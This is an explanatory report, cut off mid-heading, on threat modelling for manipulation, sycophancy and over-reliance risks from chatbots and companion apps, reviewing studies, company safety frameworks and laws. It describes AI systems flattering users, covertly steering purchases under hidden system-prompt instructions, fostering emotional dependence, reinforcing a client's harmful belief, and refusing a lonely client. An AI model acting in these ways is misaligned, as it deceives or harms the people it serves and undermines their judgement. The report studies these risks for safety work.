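# Threat modelling for manipulation and over-reliance risks from conversational AI

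## What a threat model is, and how harm through conversation differs

A threat model is a structured account of what could cause a harm, the steps that lead to it, the people exposed to it, and the points where someone could stop it. The practice comes from computer security, where engineers use it to find a system's weaknesses before an attacker does. Researchers now apply the same kind of analysis to conversational AI, meaning chatbots, assistants and companion apps that run on large language models. These models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies.

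A conversational AI system may manipulate people, influencing them by bypassing or weakening their ability to reason. People may also over-rely on it, following or depending on it more than its reliability or role justifies. A threat model for either harm has to follow what happens to the person as well as what happens in the system, and the threat modelling method used in security needs some reworking to do that.

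### Threat modelling in computer security

In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, the security consultant Adam Shostack (2024) reduces threat modelling to four questions a team asks itself: what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good job. To answer the first question, the team draws the system, often as a data flow diagram, with boxes for programs and databases and arrows for the information that passes between them. The team then lists what could go wrong at each box and arrow.

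After listing threats, some teams also rate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do, so that they know which defences to build first, as SAFECode's *Tactical Threat* (2017) explains. *Threat Modelling*, a guide that Britain's Government Digital Service wrote for its own staff, gives a simple scoring rule. Teams mark each threat from 0 to 5 for how hard the attack would be and for how much the attacker would gain, then subtract the difficulty from the gain. An easy attack (1) with a large gain (5) scores 4 and goes near the top, while a hard attack (4) with a small gain (2) scores −2 and can wait. The marks depend on who is likely to attack. GOV.UK Pay, which handles payments for public services, attracts organised criminals who want money, while the main GOV.UK website is a more likely target for state-backed groups with political motives.

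The team then picks a response to each threat on the ranked list. It can block the threat, watch for it, or accept it because fixing it would cost more than the damage. Sometimes it can remove the source of the exposure. Shostack's example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents that nobody looks at again. The last step is to check the work. GDS recommends a review every two months, and the UK Department for Education (DfE), in its guidance *Performing threat modelling*, asks for validation by people who had no part in making the model.

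STRIDE is a well-known aid for working out what can go wrong. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) set it out for Microsoft's product teams. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (changing data without permission), repudiation (doing something and being able to deny it), information disclosure, denial of service (making a system unusable) and elevation of privilege (gaining powers one should not have).

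Suppose a customer pays a bill online. An eavesdropper records the message that orders the payment and sends it to the bank again, so the money leaves the account twice. The threat is spoofing, since the bank takes the eavesdropper for the customer. The vulnerability, the flaw that makes the threat possible, is that the bank's server doesn't check for repeated messages. The attack is resending the message, and one fix is to number every message so that the server can reject repeats. GDS tells its teams not to worry about which letter of STRIDE a threat belongs under, because STRIDE helps people think of threats but is a poor way to classify them.

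### What changes with a chatbot

STRIDE works on a chatbot as it does on any other computer system. Annette, Banu and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomy of AISecOps Threat Modeling for Cloud Based Medical Chatbots*, went through the parts of a medical chatbot and listed threats such as forged network addresses, malicious database commands and disguised sounds that trick voice recognition. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which models a healthcare assistant, adds a family of "conversational threats", meaning prompts an attacker uses to make the model misbehave. With manipulation and over-reliance, the harm instead reaches the user through the model's replies. If a patient follows fluent but bad advice from a medical chatbot that nobody has tampered with, the harm fits none of the six STRIDE categories.

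Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect on the system's resources, so accidents counted from the start. Their definition leaves out the user. The resources they had in mind were files, settings and data in transit, whereas the things to protect in conversational AI are the user's judgement, relationships and peace of mind.

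A fraudster can use a chatbot to manipulate people, but a chatbot can also cause harm without an attacker. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) covers only cases in which a safety-trained model, working as intended, still produces harmful replies in ordinary conversation. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, point out that attacks have an adversary, a clear test of success and an identifiable point of failure, while psychological risk may have none of these. The GDS scoring rule cannot be applied when there is no attacker, because it subtracts the difficulty of an attack from the attacker's gain.

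Harm through conversation also doesn't require any single bad message. Akpinar and colleagues note that one affectionate or flattering reply may be harmless, while the same reply repeated and intensified over months may not be. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations donated by adult users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika. Users showed at least one behaviour linked to emotional over-reliance in 63.2% of the conversations, but only 9.8% of their individual turns contained one, so a reviewer who sampled single turns would mostly see ordinary chat.

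The user also takes part in the harm. Security practitioners have long dealt with similar cases, and Kohnfelder and Garg's examples include a fake log-on page that tricks people into typing their passwords. Falling for the page is a single identifiable mistake, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for reassurance every night, and gets it, makes no mistake on any particular night. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) give three reasons to treat conversation as a new risk profile: the system can adjust its approach to each reply, long exchanges allow influence in steps too small to notice, and people review at most a small fraction of the conversations.

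The biggest obstacle to listing forbidden outputs is that the same behaviour can help one person and hurt another. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) write in *Situating Vulnerability* that an empathic reply may console one user, entrap a second and strengthen a delusion in a third. They argue that removing the warm phrasing would not solve the problem, because a cool, practical reply can do the same damage if the user can have it without limit, and because isolated people have drawn real support from companion apps. Their argument is philosophical, not experimental, and leaves open how often each outcome occurs, but it is a reason against scoring replies without considering the people who receive them.

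Shostack's four questions still apply to harm through conversation, since none of them mentions computers. But the diagram of the system has to include the user, the history of the user's relationship with the AI, and the people around the user, which is why much of the work divides the diagram into layers.

### Where the concern came from

Engineers were studying misplaced reliance on machines long before chatbots worked well. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviewed decades of research on the subject and opened with disasters. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated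 controllers that would have helped them. The review recommended calibration, which means matching people's trust in a machine to what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities.

Lee and See also stressed that people respond to technology socially. Software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" tended to appeal to dominant users, while more tentative wording tended to appeal to submissive ones. The finding predates language models by years, but it is directly relevant to them because they can adopt any tone.

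Early catalogues of language-model risks included harm through conversation. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, listed 21 risks in six areas, one of which covered harms from human-computer interaction. They warned that people who treat a chatbot as human-like may place undue confidence in it, even when they know it is a machine. In their hypothetical example, an anxious user asks for therapy and the chatbot claims to be a fully qualified practitioner. Another entry described how a system could exploit trust to draw out private information, through nudging or the framing of a conversation. A shorter conference version, *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (2022), kept the 21 risks and six areas.

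In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", and put both over-reliance and manipulation under "anticipated". The donated conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied show that this label is now well out of date.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does, including influence by good reasons. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, a fitness coach uses rational persuasion when explaining the proven health benefits of exercise, and manipulation when shaming the client's body. The same coach may do both in one session, and El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, so anyone who labels transcripts should expect mixed cases.

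Deception is manipulation that creates a false belief. A man who invents a hospital bill to get a loan from his brother deceives him. If he instead waits until his brother is tired and tearful after a funeral and then brings up an old favour, he manipulates him without saying anything false. Testing that only checks facts will catch the invented bill but miss the appeal to the old favour.

Coercion uses threats or force to remove a person's choices, but leaves their reasoning intact. An employer coerces a worker by telling her to sign a contract or lose her job. The employer manipulates her if he instead gives her the contract at the end of a double shift, counting on her being too tired to read it. Unlike coercion, which is open, manipulation is usually covert, though philosophers dispute whether it has to be.

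They also commonly define manipulation as intentional, which is awkward when the influence comes from a language model. El-Sayed and colleagues instead define manipulative *outputs* as text likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour, by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. An analyst can apply that definition to a transcript without deciding what the model intends. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, keep the word "deliberately" in their definition, but they too count visible behaviour.

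### Over-reliance, emotional dependence and sycophancy

Lee and See define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. A driver in an unfamiliar city may distrust the satnav but follow it anyway because there is no time to read a map. Surveys of whether people trust a chatbot are therefore a limited guide to what they do with its answers.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines over-reliance narrowly, as accepting an incorrect recommendation. This makes over-reliance easy to count, because an experimenter can plant errors and see which ones end up in people's finished work. The broader definition, reliance beyond what the system's reliability or role justifies, also includes cases where the answer happens to be right. A parent who asks a chatbot for a child's medicine dose and gives it without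 checking has over-relied even if the dose was correct. The broader definition is more useful for a threat model because the habit of not checking is in place before an error occurs.

Emotional dependence means needing an AI system for comfort or company to a degree that harms the person or displaces other relationships. A student who copies a wrong date from a chatbot's answer has over-relied on it but may feel no attachment to it. A man who cannot sleep without talking to his companion app, and who has stopped ringing his sister, depends on it emotionally even if everything it tells him is true. Nguyen and colleagues, who call the behavioural side of emotional dependence "emotional overreliance", look for reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the person's autonomy, rather than for wrong answers. Affection for a chatbot or frequent use of one does not qualify by itself.

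Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. People easily mistake it for kindness, but a kind friend who admires the work in a business plan can still say that the rent is too high, while a sycophantic friend would just call the plan brilliant. Unlike manipulation, sycophancy can do harm without steering users towards a new belief or decision, by making them more certain of what they already think.

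### Process and outcome, hazard and harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can harm people. Process harm is the wrong in the attempt itself, whether or not it succeeds. A salesman who exploits a widow's loneliness has wronged her even if she buys nothing. Outcome harm is the damage that results from a change in a person's beliefs or actions. It can also occur without manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe someone who is persuaded by good arguments to give a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

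Whether a threat model tracks process or outcomes matters in practice. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes, since it prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A developer testing a model before release has to focus on process, because the model's behaviour can be observed but its effects on the public cannot yet be. Measuring process may not be a reliable substitute for measuring outcomes. In experiments at Google DeepMind, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative behaviour did not consistently predict its success.

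In safety engineering, a hazard is a source or situation that could do damage, a risk factor is something observable that makes damage more likely, and harm is the damage itself. On a flight of icy steps, the ice is the hazard, worn shoes are a risk factor and a broken wrist is the harm. With a companion app, the hazard might be a product that is available at all hours and tuned to please. A reply that presents the app as better than human company is a risk factor, and the harm is that the user lets friendships go.

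Akpinar and colleagues build their monitoring on this distinction. They detect eight risk factors in a model's replies, including claims to have emotions and promises to always agree with the user. They do not infer harm from any single detection, because harm depends on facts about the user that the monitoring system cannot access. Nguyen and colleagues' study supports this caution. Behaviours linked to over-reliance appeared in nearly two thirds of the conversations they studied, but signs of actual harm to the user or the user's relationships appeared in 10.5%. That figure covers only harm that surfaced in the chat, so it would miss a user who had stopped seeing friends but never mentioned it to the app.

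## Setting the scope: sources of influence, people at risk and severity thresholds

The scope of a threat model is the team's agreement on whose influence to examine, whom to protect, and how severe a harm must be to count. Depending on that scope, a threat model may include or omit a user who drifts away from friends because of a companion app.

### Who or what is doing the influencing

Different sources of influence call for different defences. A fraudster might use a chatbot to write affectionate messages to a lonely widower. The company that runs the chatbot can look for accounts used this way and close them. The widower does not use the chatbot and may not know it exists, so a scope limited to users leaves him out.

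A business that builds a product on another company's model can also be a source of influence. It writes the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before the customer types anything, and can use it to promote its own goods. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how well this works in two experiments with 2,012 people. Participants chose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored.

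In one experiment, people who used search to choose a free e-book picked a sponsored one 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% that random picking would give. People who used a chatbot with instructions they never saw to promote the sponsored books picked one 61.2% of the time, and most of them didn't notice the steering. Adding a "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. When the researchers told the model to hide its intent, participants' accuracy at detecting the promotion fell below 10%. Choosing a free e-book is a low-stakes decision, and people may be warier when choosing a mortgage.

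*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested twelve models and found that a thirty-token request from the user (a sentence or two) removed the bias towards sponsored products in all of them. But a user has to suspect something before making the request, and most of Salvi's participants did not. *Just Ask for a Table* also singles out harmful sponsored products as the case that policy should address, because educating users does not solve it.

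The developer of the model may have similar motives on a larger scale. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) cites Google's 2024 advertising revenue of more than $260 billion to show how much money is at stake in putting adverts into chatbot answers. In its example, a family planning a trip to New York talks about sights, then hotels, transport and the budget, and each turn in the conversation is an opening for a different advertiser. OpenAI already has help pages on adverts in ChatGPT, cited in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). The US Federal Trade Commission treats an advert as deceptive if it misleads people into thinking it is independent advice. If labels work as poorly elsewhere as they did for Salvi and colleagues, a company could follow that rule by labelling its adverts and still steer its users.

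Companion apps have a different incentive because they make money from people who keep coming back. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that these apps use emotionally manipulative design to turn intimacy into a product. Users become deeply attached to apps that promise a connection but cannot reciprocate it.

*The Fake Friend Dilemma* (Erickson, 2026) describes the general problem of people trusting an AI agent that appears supportive while it pursues goals at odds with their own. It groups the resulting harms under covert advertising, political propaganda, behavioural nudging and surveillance. For example, a chatbot might respond sympathetically to someone describing months of bad sleep, then recommend a sponsor's pills in the same tone, which makes the recommendation more persuasive. The paper's argument is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens, but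 a scoping team can apply it by listing everyone who pays for the assistant and what they want from its users.

A model could also have goals of its own that nobody chose for it, and influence people in order to reach them.

Often, though, no one intends the influence. Developers train models partly on what people approve of, and people tend to approve of agreement, so a model can learn to flatter. This happened with a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) separates reliability failures, such as a confidently worded mistake that the user believes, from strategic deception. It also points out that a speaker can change someone's decision by choosing which true facts to disclose.

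Published frameworks don't cover all these sources. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on its most dangerous capabilities, plans safeguards against malicious users and misaligned models (those that cause harm by themselves), which OpenAI calls two of the main ways that risks come about. Neither category includes a business that writes a slanted system prompt or a developer that profits from long conversations. A company is badly placed to list its own income as a threat, which is a good reason to have outsiders check the scope before the rest of the threat modelling begins.

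### Who is exposed

The usual way to decide who needs extra protection is to list vulnerable groups, such as children, older adults and people with psychiatric diagnoses. Xu and colleagues argue that no such list can be complete, since bereaved people, carers and refugees have an equally good claim to be on it. The categories also overlap, as in their example of a user who is 78, lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. A system with separate rules for old, ill and isolated people can apply the strictest one, so that the person with the most troubles gets the most restrictions, or whichever rule happens to match first.

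A list also treats vulnerability as permanent when it often isn't. Someone who is doing well in January may be struggling by March, after a divorce or a lost job. And a person can be hard to mislead about facts but easily hurt by an emotional attachment.

Xu and colleagues suggest that teams look for vulnerable situations instead. They define a situation by the user's condition, the topic of conversation, the pattern developing in the user's relationship with the chatbot, and the setting, which includes features such as memory and round-the-clock availability. A recently widowed man is in no particular danger when he asks a chatbot for a recipe, but he is in a vulnerable situation if he talks to it every night about his wife and has begun to say that nobody else understands.

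They keep group membership as a starting assumption, above all for children. A chatbot may shape what a child expects from other people before the child can question it, and nothing in the conversation would reveal this. The problem extends further than they recognise, because their approach depends on users showing their situation through what they say and do, and adults may not do so either. A team should therefore also use what it knows from outside the chat, such as who the product is marketed to and what people use it for.

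Protective measures can also cause harm. A person whose distress comes from not being believed may take a suddenly cool, cautious reply as another dismissal. Users turned away by one service may move to another with no safeguards or monitoring. Xu and colleagues don't measure how often either happens, but both are plausible enough that the scope should include the effects of the team's own safeguards.

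### How bad the harm must be: two companies' answers

Two imaginary cases show how much the scope depends on the severity threshold. In one, a political group uses chatbots to persuade millions of voters that polling day has moved. In the other, a man talks to a companion app every night for a year and gradually gives up his friends.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, version 3.1) is built around "critical capability levels", which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if Google did nothing to prevent it. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a level for manipulation in September 2025, which Google still labels "exploratory". A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and if extra harm "at severe scale" could reasonably follow, though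 Google does not quantify "severe".

Google classes this threshold as misuse, which it defines as threat actors using a model to cause harm. The election campaign could qualify, but the case of the man with the companion app does not, because it involves no threat actor and the loss of one man's friendships is not harm at a severe scale.

The framework also recommends how securely developers should guard a model that reaches the threshold. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run it without its safeguards. For manipulation, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which aims to stop insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends the much stricter level 4 for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams. Google stops at 2+ for manipulation because, it argues, the harm develops more slowly and society can defend itself against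 large-scale misuse, so security that seriously slowed innovation would not be justified.

This is a reasonable argument about theft, because a stolen model that manipulates people leaves more time to respond than one that helps build a weapon. The appeal to social defences is weaker, since people can only defend themselves against influence they notice, and most people in Salvi's experiments did not notice it.

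In April 2026 Google added a lower tier, "tracked capability levels", for harm that is significant but not severe. The tier covers weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misaligned models, but not manipulation, though Google says it may extend the tier to other risks. The framework treats a model that reaches none of the levels as an acceptable risk. Google leaves lesser harms to its other safety practices.

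OpenAI went further and removed persuasion from its main framework altogether. The first version had set a "Critical" level for a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In April 2025, version 2 dropped the category. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it closely tracks only capabilities whose risks meet five criteria:

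- there is a plausible path to the harm;
- OpenAI can measure the capability;
- the harm would be severe on the definition above;
- the harm was not possible with existing tools before advanced AI;
- the harm is immediate, or nobody can undo it.

OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria and that many of its problems need societal solutions, but it doesn't say which criteria persuasion fails. A man slowly losing his friends is clearly not severe enough to qualify. The election campaign is harder to exclude, because a country cannot easily rerun a vote. Although propagandists existed before chatbots, the relevant criterion is whether they could have worked at the same scale and cost.

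Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agreed that persuasion needs a response from society but wrote that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". OpenAI also didn't put persuasion in the new framework's "research categories", though it could have. These cover dangers that don't yet meet the criteria but deserve more study. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse.

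In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs on new models. In this test, another language model judges whether replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. OpenAI reported that the August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model scored 0.507 and the October version 0.976, where 1 would mean that no reply broke the rules. The test conversations don't represent ordinary traffic, so the scores don't show how often the problem arises in daily use. The scores also measure replies, not effects on users. But the test would at least cover how the companion app talks to the lonely man, which the Preparedness Framework would not.

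In May 2026 OpenAI published a further document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. It names harmful manipulation as one of four major risks, with influence operations and election interference as examples. Its definition of severe harm includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, a far lower threshold than in the Preparedness Framework. The document sets out risk tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation, which OpenAI again calls "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring after release suits manipulation better than testing before release.

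*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The hacking ability of a new model, Astra, prompted the change, not concerns about persuasion. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still referred readers to the April 2025 version of the framework.

### How bad the harm must be: what the law counts

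Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Harm to one person can meet this threshold, which is much lower than thousands of deaths.

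The man with the companion app might still fall outside the ban. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers significant harm that builds up over time, but doubts that it will prevent harm from long, manipulative conversations with a chatbot. A chatbot may worsen someone's low mood over months through exchanges that each seem insignificant. Krook's doubt is persuasive because such harm would be hard to prove. A lawyer would have to show that the app used a manipulative technique and that this, rather than the man's existing loneliness, caused the damage. The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Krook thinks this does little for someone who already knows and is attached anyway, and cites evidence that such labels can increase trust.

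The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, covers the other end of the scale. It helps developers of the most powerful models show that they comply with the Act, and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they should assess. The Code defines this as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, which fits the election campaign well but not the lonely man.

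California and China both define scope first by type of product. California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and applies to systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. The duties apply without proof of severe harm, which makes the law simple to follow and check. However, it excludes bots that only do customer service, and an adult's gradual withdrawal from friends triggers none of the main duties.

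Of these, the draft measures on human-like AI services that China's internet regulator published for comment in December 2025 have the widest scope. The draft forbids companies from designing services to replace users' social lives or make users dependent. It requires companies to assess how dependent users have become, step in when users show worrying signs, and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. The man with the companion app is the sort of person the draft is meant to protect, but protecting him would require the company to monitor his emotional state, which is itself a serious intrusion.

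### Narrow or wide

A narrow scope is easier to act on. If a threshold is high and clear, a company can test whether a model crosses it, delay the release if it does and explain the decision to a regulator. A long list of mild harms may produce so many warnings that staff stop reading them. OpenAI says it set its threshold high so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A narrow scope also leaves more room for ordinary persuasion and for warm conversations that do people good.

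A wide scope is better at catching harm that accumulates. Suppose an assistant with 50 million users steers each of them into spending an extra $40 a year. Each loss is small, but the total is $2 billion a year, twice the $1 billion figure in OpenAI's governance framework. That figure applies to a single incident, so the combined loss might never count. Harm can also accumulate over one person's life. Xu and colleagues warn that constant validation can lead a user to hear disagreement as a lack of care.

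OpenAI found a problem with emotional reliance far below its severe-harm threshold, devised a test to measure it and reported a large improvement from one version of the model to the next. This weakens the common argument that the scope should stay narrow because less severe harms are hard to measure.

Two thresholds with different consequences would be better. Severe harm should be able to stop a release, while smaller harms should trigger monitoring and repair once they become frequent. Google already works roughly this way for weapons and AI research, and its reasoning about manipulation doesn't rule out doing the same there.

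### A scope statement for an advice assistant

Compass is an imaginary assistant that answers adults' questions about money, work and family. It remembers past conversations. The company that runs it built it on another developer's model, sells subscriptions and takes commission on some of the financial products Compass recommends. A scope statement for Compass might read as follows.

| Decision | What the team chose | Why |
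|---|---|---|
| System | Whole histories of conversations, including memory and paid recommendations | Single replies can look harmless |
| Sources included | Firms that pay commission; the company's own sales and usage targets; flattery that nobody intended; users who want help manipulating someone else | The team can change or block all of these |
| Source left out | Goals of the model's own | The model's developer tests for these, and Compass reviews the results |
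| People | Users, and the people they write to or make decisions for | A bad answer about care for an elderly parent hurts the parent |
| Extra protection | Anyone under 18 who gets past the age check; anyone whose chats show recent grief, debt or job loss, or growing isolation | Age is a starting assumption, and the other circumstances can change |
| Severe harm | A death, a serious injury, the loss of a home, or a loss of more than three months' income, where Compass's replies contributed | One case is enough to suspend the feature involved |
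| Lesser harm | Repeated steering towards dearer products; users who stop consulting anyone else | The team tracks the rate every month and must act if it rises |
| Failed attempts | A manipulative reply counts even if the user ignores it | The attempt is a wrong in itself, and the next user may not ignore it |
| Not counted | Honest advice that changes someone's mind; fondness for Compass with no sign of harm | Neither is manipulation or dependence |
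| Review | Every two months, with a reviewer from outside the company | Staff may be slow to question their own targets |

Suppose a user has just lost his job, and Compass recommends a loan that pays it commission and costs him £30 a month more than a rival's. The team records a lesser harm and checks how many other users got the same advice. If he falls behind on the payments and loses his flat, the case becomes severe, and the team suspends loan recommendations while it investigates. The limit of three months' income is a judgement, and another team could defend two months or six, but setting a figure in advance stops the company from choosing one after it has seen the complaint.

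## Choosing the layers

Suppose a man follows Compass's advice about his pension and loses money. The model may often be wrong about pensions. The advice to check with an expert may come at the end of a long answer, where few people read it. Or he may have read it and found that the nearest free adviser had a four-month waiting list. The team can test the model by asking it a few hundred pension questions and marking the answers. It has to watch people use the product to learn whether they read the advice to check with an expert, and neither test would reveal the waiting list.

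A layer is one level at which a team analyses a risk. Teams use layers to separate causes like these because each cause needs its own evidence and fix. A team that records the case only as "bad pension advice" will probably retrain the model and leave the buried sentence where it is.

Separate layers also let researchers find out how a cause relates to a harm. Nguyen and colleagues could only compare how common over-reliance and visible harm were because they recorded the two separately.

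Five published schemes divide the problem differently: by distance from the model, by the fit between user and system, by time, by cause and effect, and by the flow of personal data.

### Distance from the model

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) divides safety testing into three layers. The capability layer covers what the system does when researchers test it in isolation, the human interaction layer covers what happens to the people who use it, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on society, the economy and the environment.

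The idea comes from safety engineering. In a tightly controlled plant, engineers could check each part and judge the safety of the whole from those checks. That method fails when people and software can act together in many ways, because their combination can cause harm even if every part works.

Misinformation shows what each layer adds. A capability test measures how often a model states falsehoods. Researchers need human participants to find out whether anyone believes them, because that depends on who is reading, why, and whether the product labels the text as machine-made. The effect on public knowledge also depends on social conditions, such as whether a country has fact-checkers and institutions that people trust.

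The methods differ by layer. To evaluate capability, researchers use fixed sets of questions, human ratings and deliberate attempts to make the model fail. To evaluate human interaction, they run experiments, study users and monitor how people use the released product. To evaluate systemic impact, they use pilot releases, impact assessments and forecasts. A team can work on all three layers at once because none requires another to be finished first.

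Capability tests can measure a model's propensity to manipulate, meaning how often it shows manipulative behaviour under stated conditions. Efficacy, meaning how much that behaviour changes what people believe or do, has to be measured at the human interaction layer. Propensity does not reliably predict efficacy, so a team needs to measure both.

When Weidinger and colleagues collected the existing safety tests in 2023, they found that most dealt with capability and that there was a marked shortage of tests for harm to human autonomy, such as a trusted chatbot nudging someone into unsafe behaviour. Experiments such as Salvi's have since begun to fill the gap. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) sets out the same three-layer scheme and treats capability results as early indicators that cannot establish real-world harm by themselves.

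The scheme helps a team see what kind of evidence it lacks, but it does little to identify what went wrong in a conversation. The human interaction layer is very broad, covering confusing menus, over-reliance and the distress of workers who label disturbing output. An experiment might show that people made worse decisions after using a chatbot, but not whether they missed a warning, misunderstood an answer or were swayed by flattery.

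### Fit between user and system

The Layered Cognitive Alignment Model (*LCAM*; Reani and Tian, 2026) divides the conversation itself into five layers. It measures success by how well the system's behaviour fits the user's goals, the demands of the task and the norms of the setting. Each layer corresponds to something a user needs from a conversation, and each can fail in two directions. Underfit means the system gives too little support. Overreach means it gives too much, or gives a kind of support that the situation does not warrant or that reduces the user's independence.

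| Layer | What the user needs | Example of underfit | Example of overreach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | To notice what matters | A warning deep inside a dense answer | So much formatting that attention scatters |
| Semantic | To share the system's meaning | A key term with no definition | A confident guess at what the user wants |
| Affective | A suitable emotional tone | Coldness or dismissal | Simulated intimacy or flattery |
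| Cognitive | To reason about the answer | No mention of trade-offs | A decision made on the user's behalf |
| Ethical | To understand the system's authority and limits | Silence about what it cannot do | A paternalistic refusal to help |

The two directions matter because a fix for one can cause the other. Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues (2025) give an example of each in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*. They spent 18 months with seven trained peer counsellors who were writing instructions to make language models act as therapists, and asked three licensed psychologists to review 27 simulated sessions. The simulations used clients' words from published sessions with human counsellors, and a model wrote the counsellor's next reply. Across the study, they identified 15 kinds of ethical violation.

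In one simulated session, the client wrote that she was a burden and that her father's behaviour made her feel he wished she had not been born. The chatbot replied that she had shared "a very significant pain", repeated both ideas and called this a heavy burden to bear. The psychologists objected that the chatbot had reinforced an unhealthy belief instead of helping her question it.

Reani and Tian apply their layers to this exchange:

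- **Cognitive.** This is their main diagnosis. By mirroring the belief, the chatbot took away an opportunity to reconsider it, which they class as overreach.
- **Affective.** The warmth was out of proportion to the risk of strengthening a harmful belief, so this too was overreach.
- **Semantic.** The chatbot failed to separate the client's pain, her interpretation of her father's behaviour, and the question of whether the interpretation was true.
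- **Ethical.** The chatbot acted as a therapist without a therapist's competence or accountability.

The perceptual layer plays no part in their diagnosis, since the reply was short and hid nothing.

The layers are useful here because each leads to a different fix. The chatbot could ask what the father actually did (semantic), acknowledge the pain without endorsing the belief (affective), invite other explanations (cognitive), and say that it is not a therapist and where to find one (ethical). A reviewer who wrote only "too much empathy" might ask only for a cooler tone.

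Parts of the diagnosis are disputable. The semantic criticism is the weakest, because the chatbot spoke of a "feeling" that the father "might" wish this. The cognitive failure could equally count as underfit, since the reply did not help the client question her belief. Reani and Tian also take the "burden" remark as a sign that the conversation was making her worse. But if she said it in a session with a human counsellor, as the study's method implies, it is not evidence of how anyone reacted to the chatbot.

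Another simulated session failed in the opposite direction. A client wrote of feeling lonely and depressed, and the chatbot said it couldn't help and suggested talking to a professional or a trusted person. One psychologist pointed out that the client had described being rejected and that the chatbot had now rejected them too. In LCAM's terms, this is affective underfit. A company that responded to the first case by making its chatbot avoid painful subjects would produce more cases like the second. The models in Iftikhar and colleagues' study ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3, all long out of date, so the exchanges illustrate the two failures but don't show how common they are now.

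LCAM works best on a stretch of conversation that a reviewer can read. A transcript can show that a chatbot was too intimate, but not that its owner earns more when lonely people stay online. Reani and Tian acknowledge that their model does not replace analysis of political economy or structural inequality. They also warn that a developer could use the same layers to make false intimacy more effective.

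### Time

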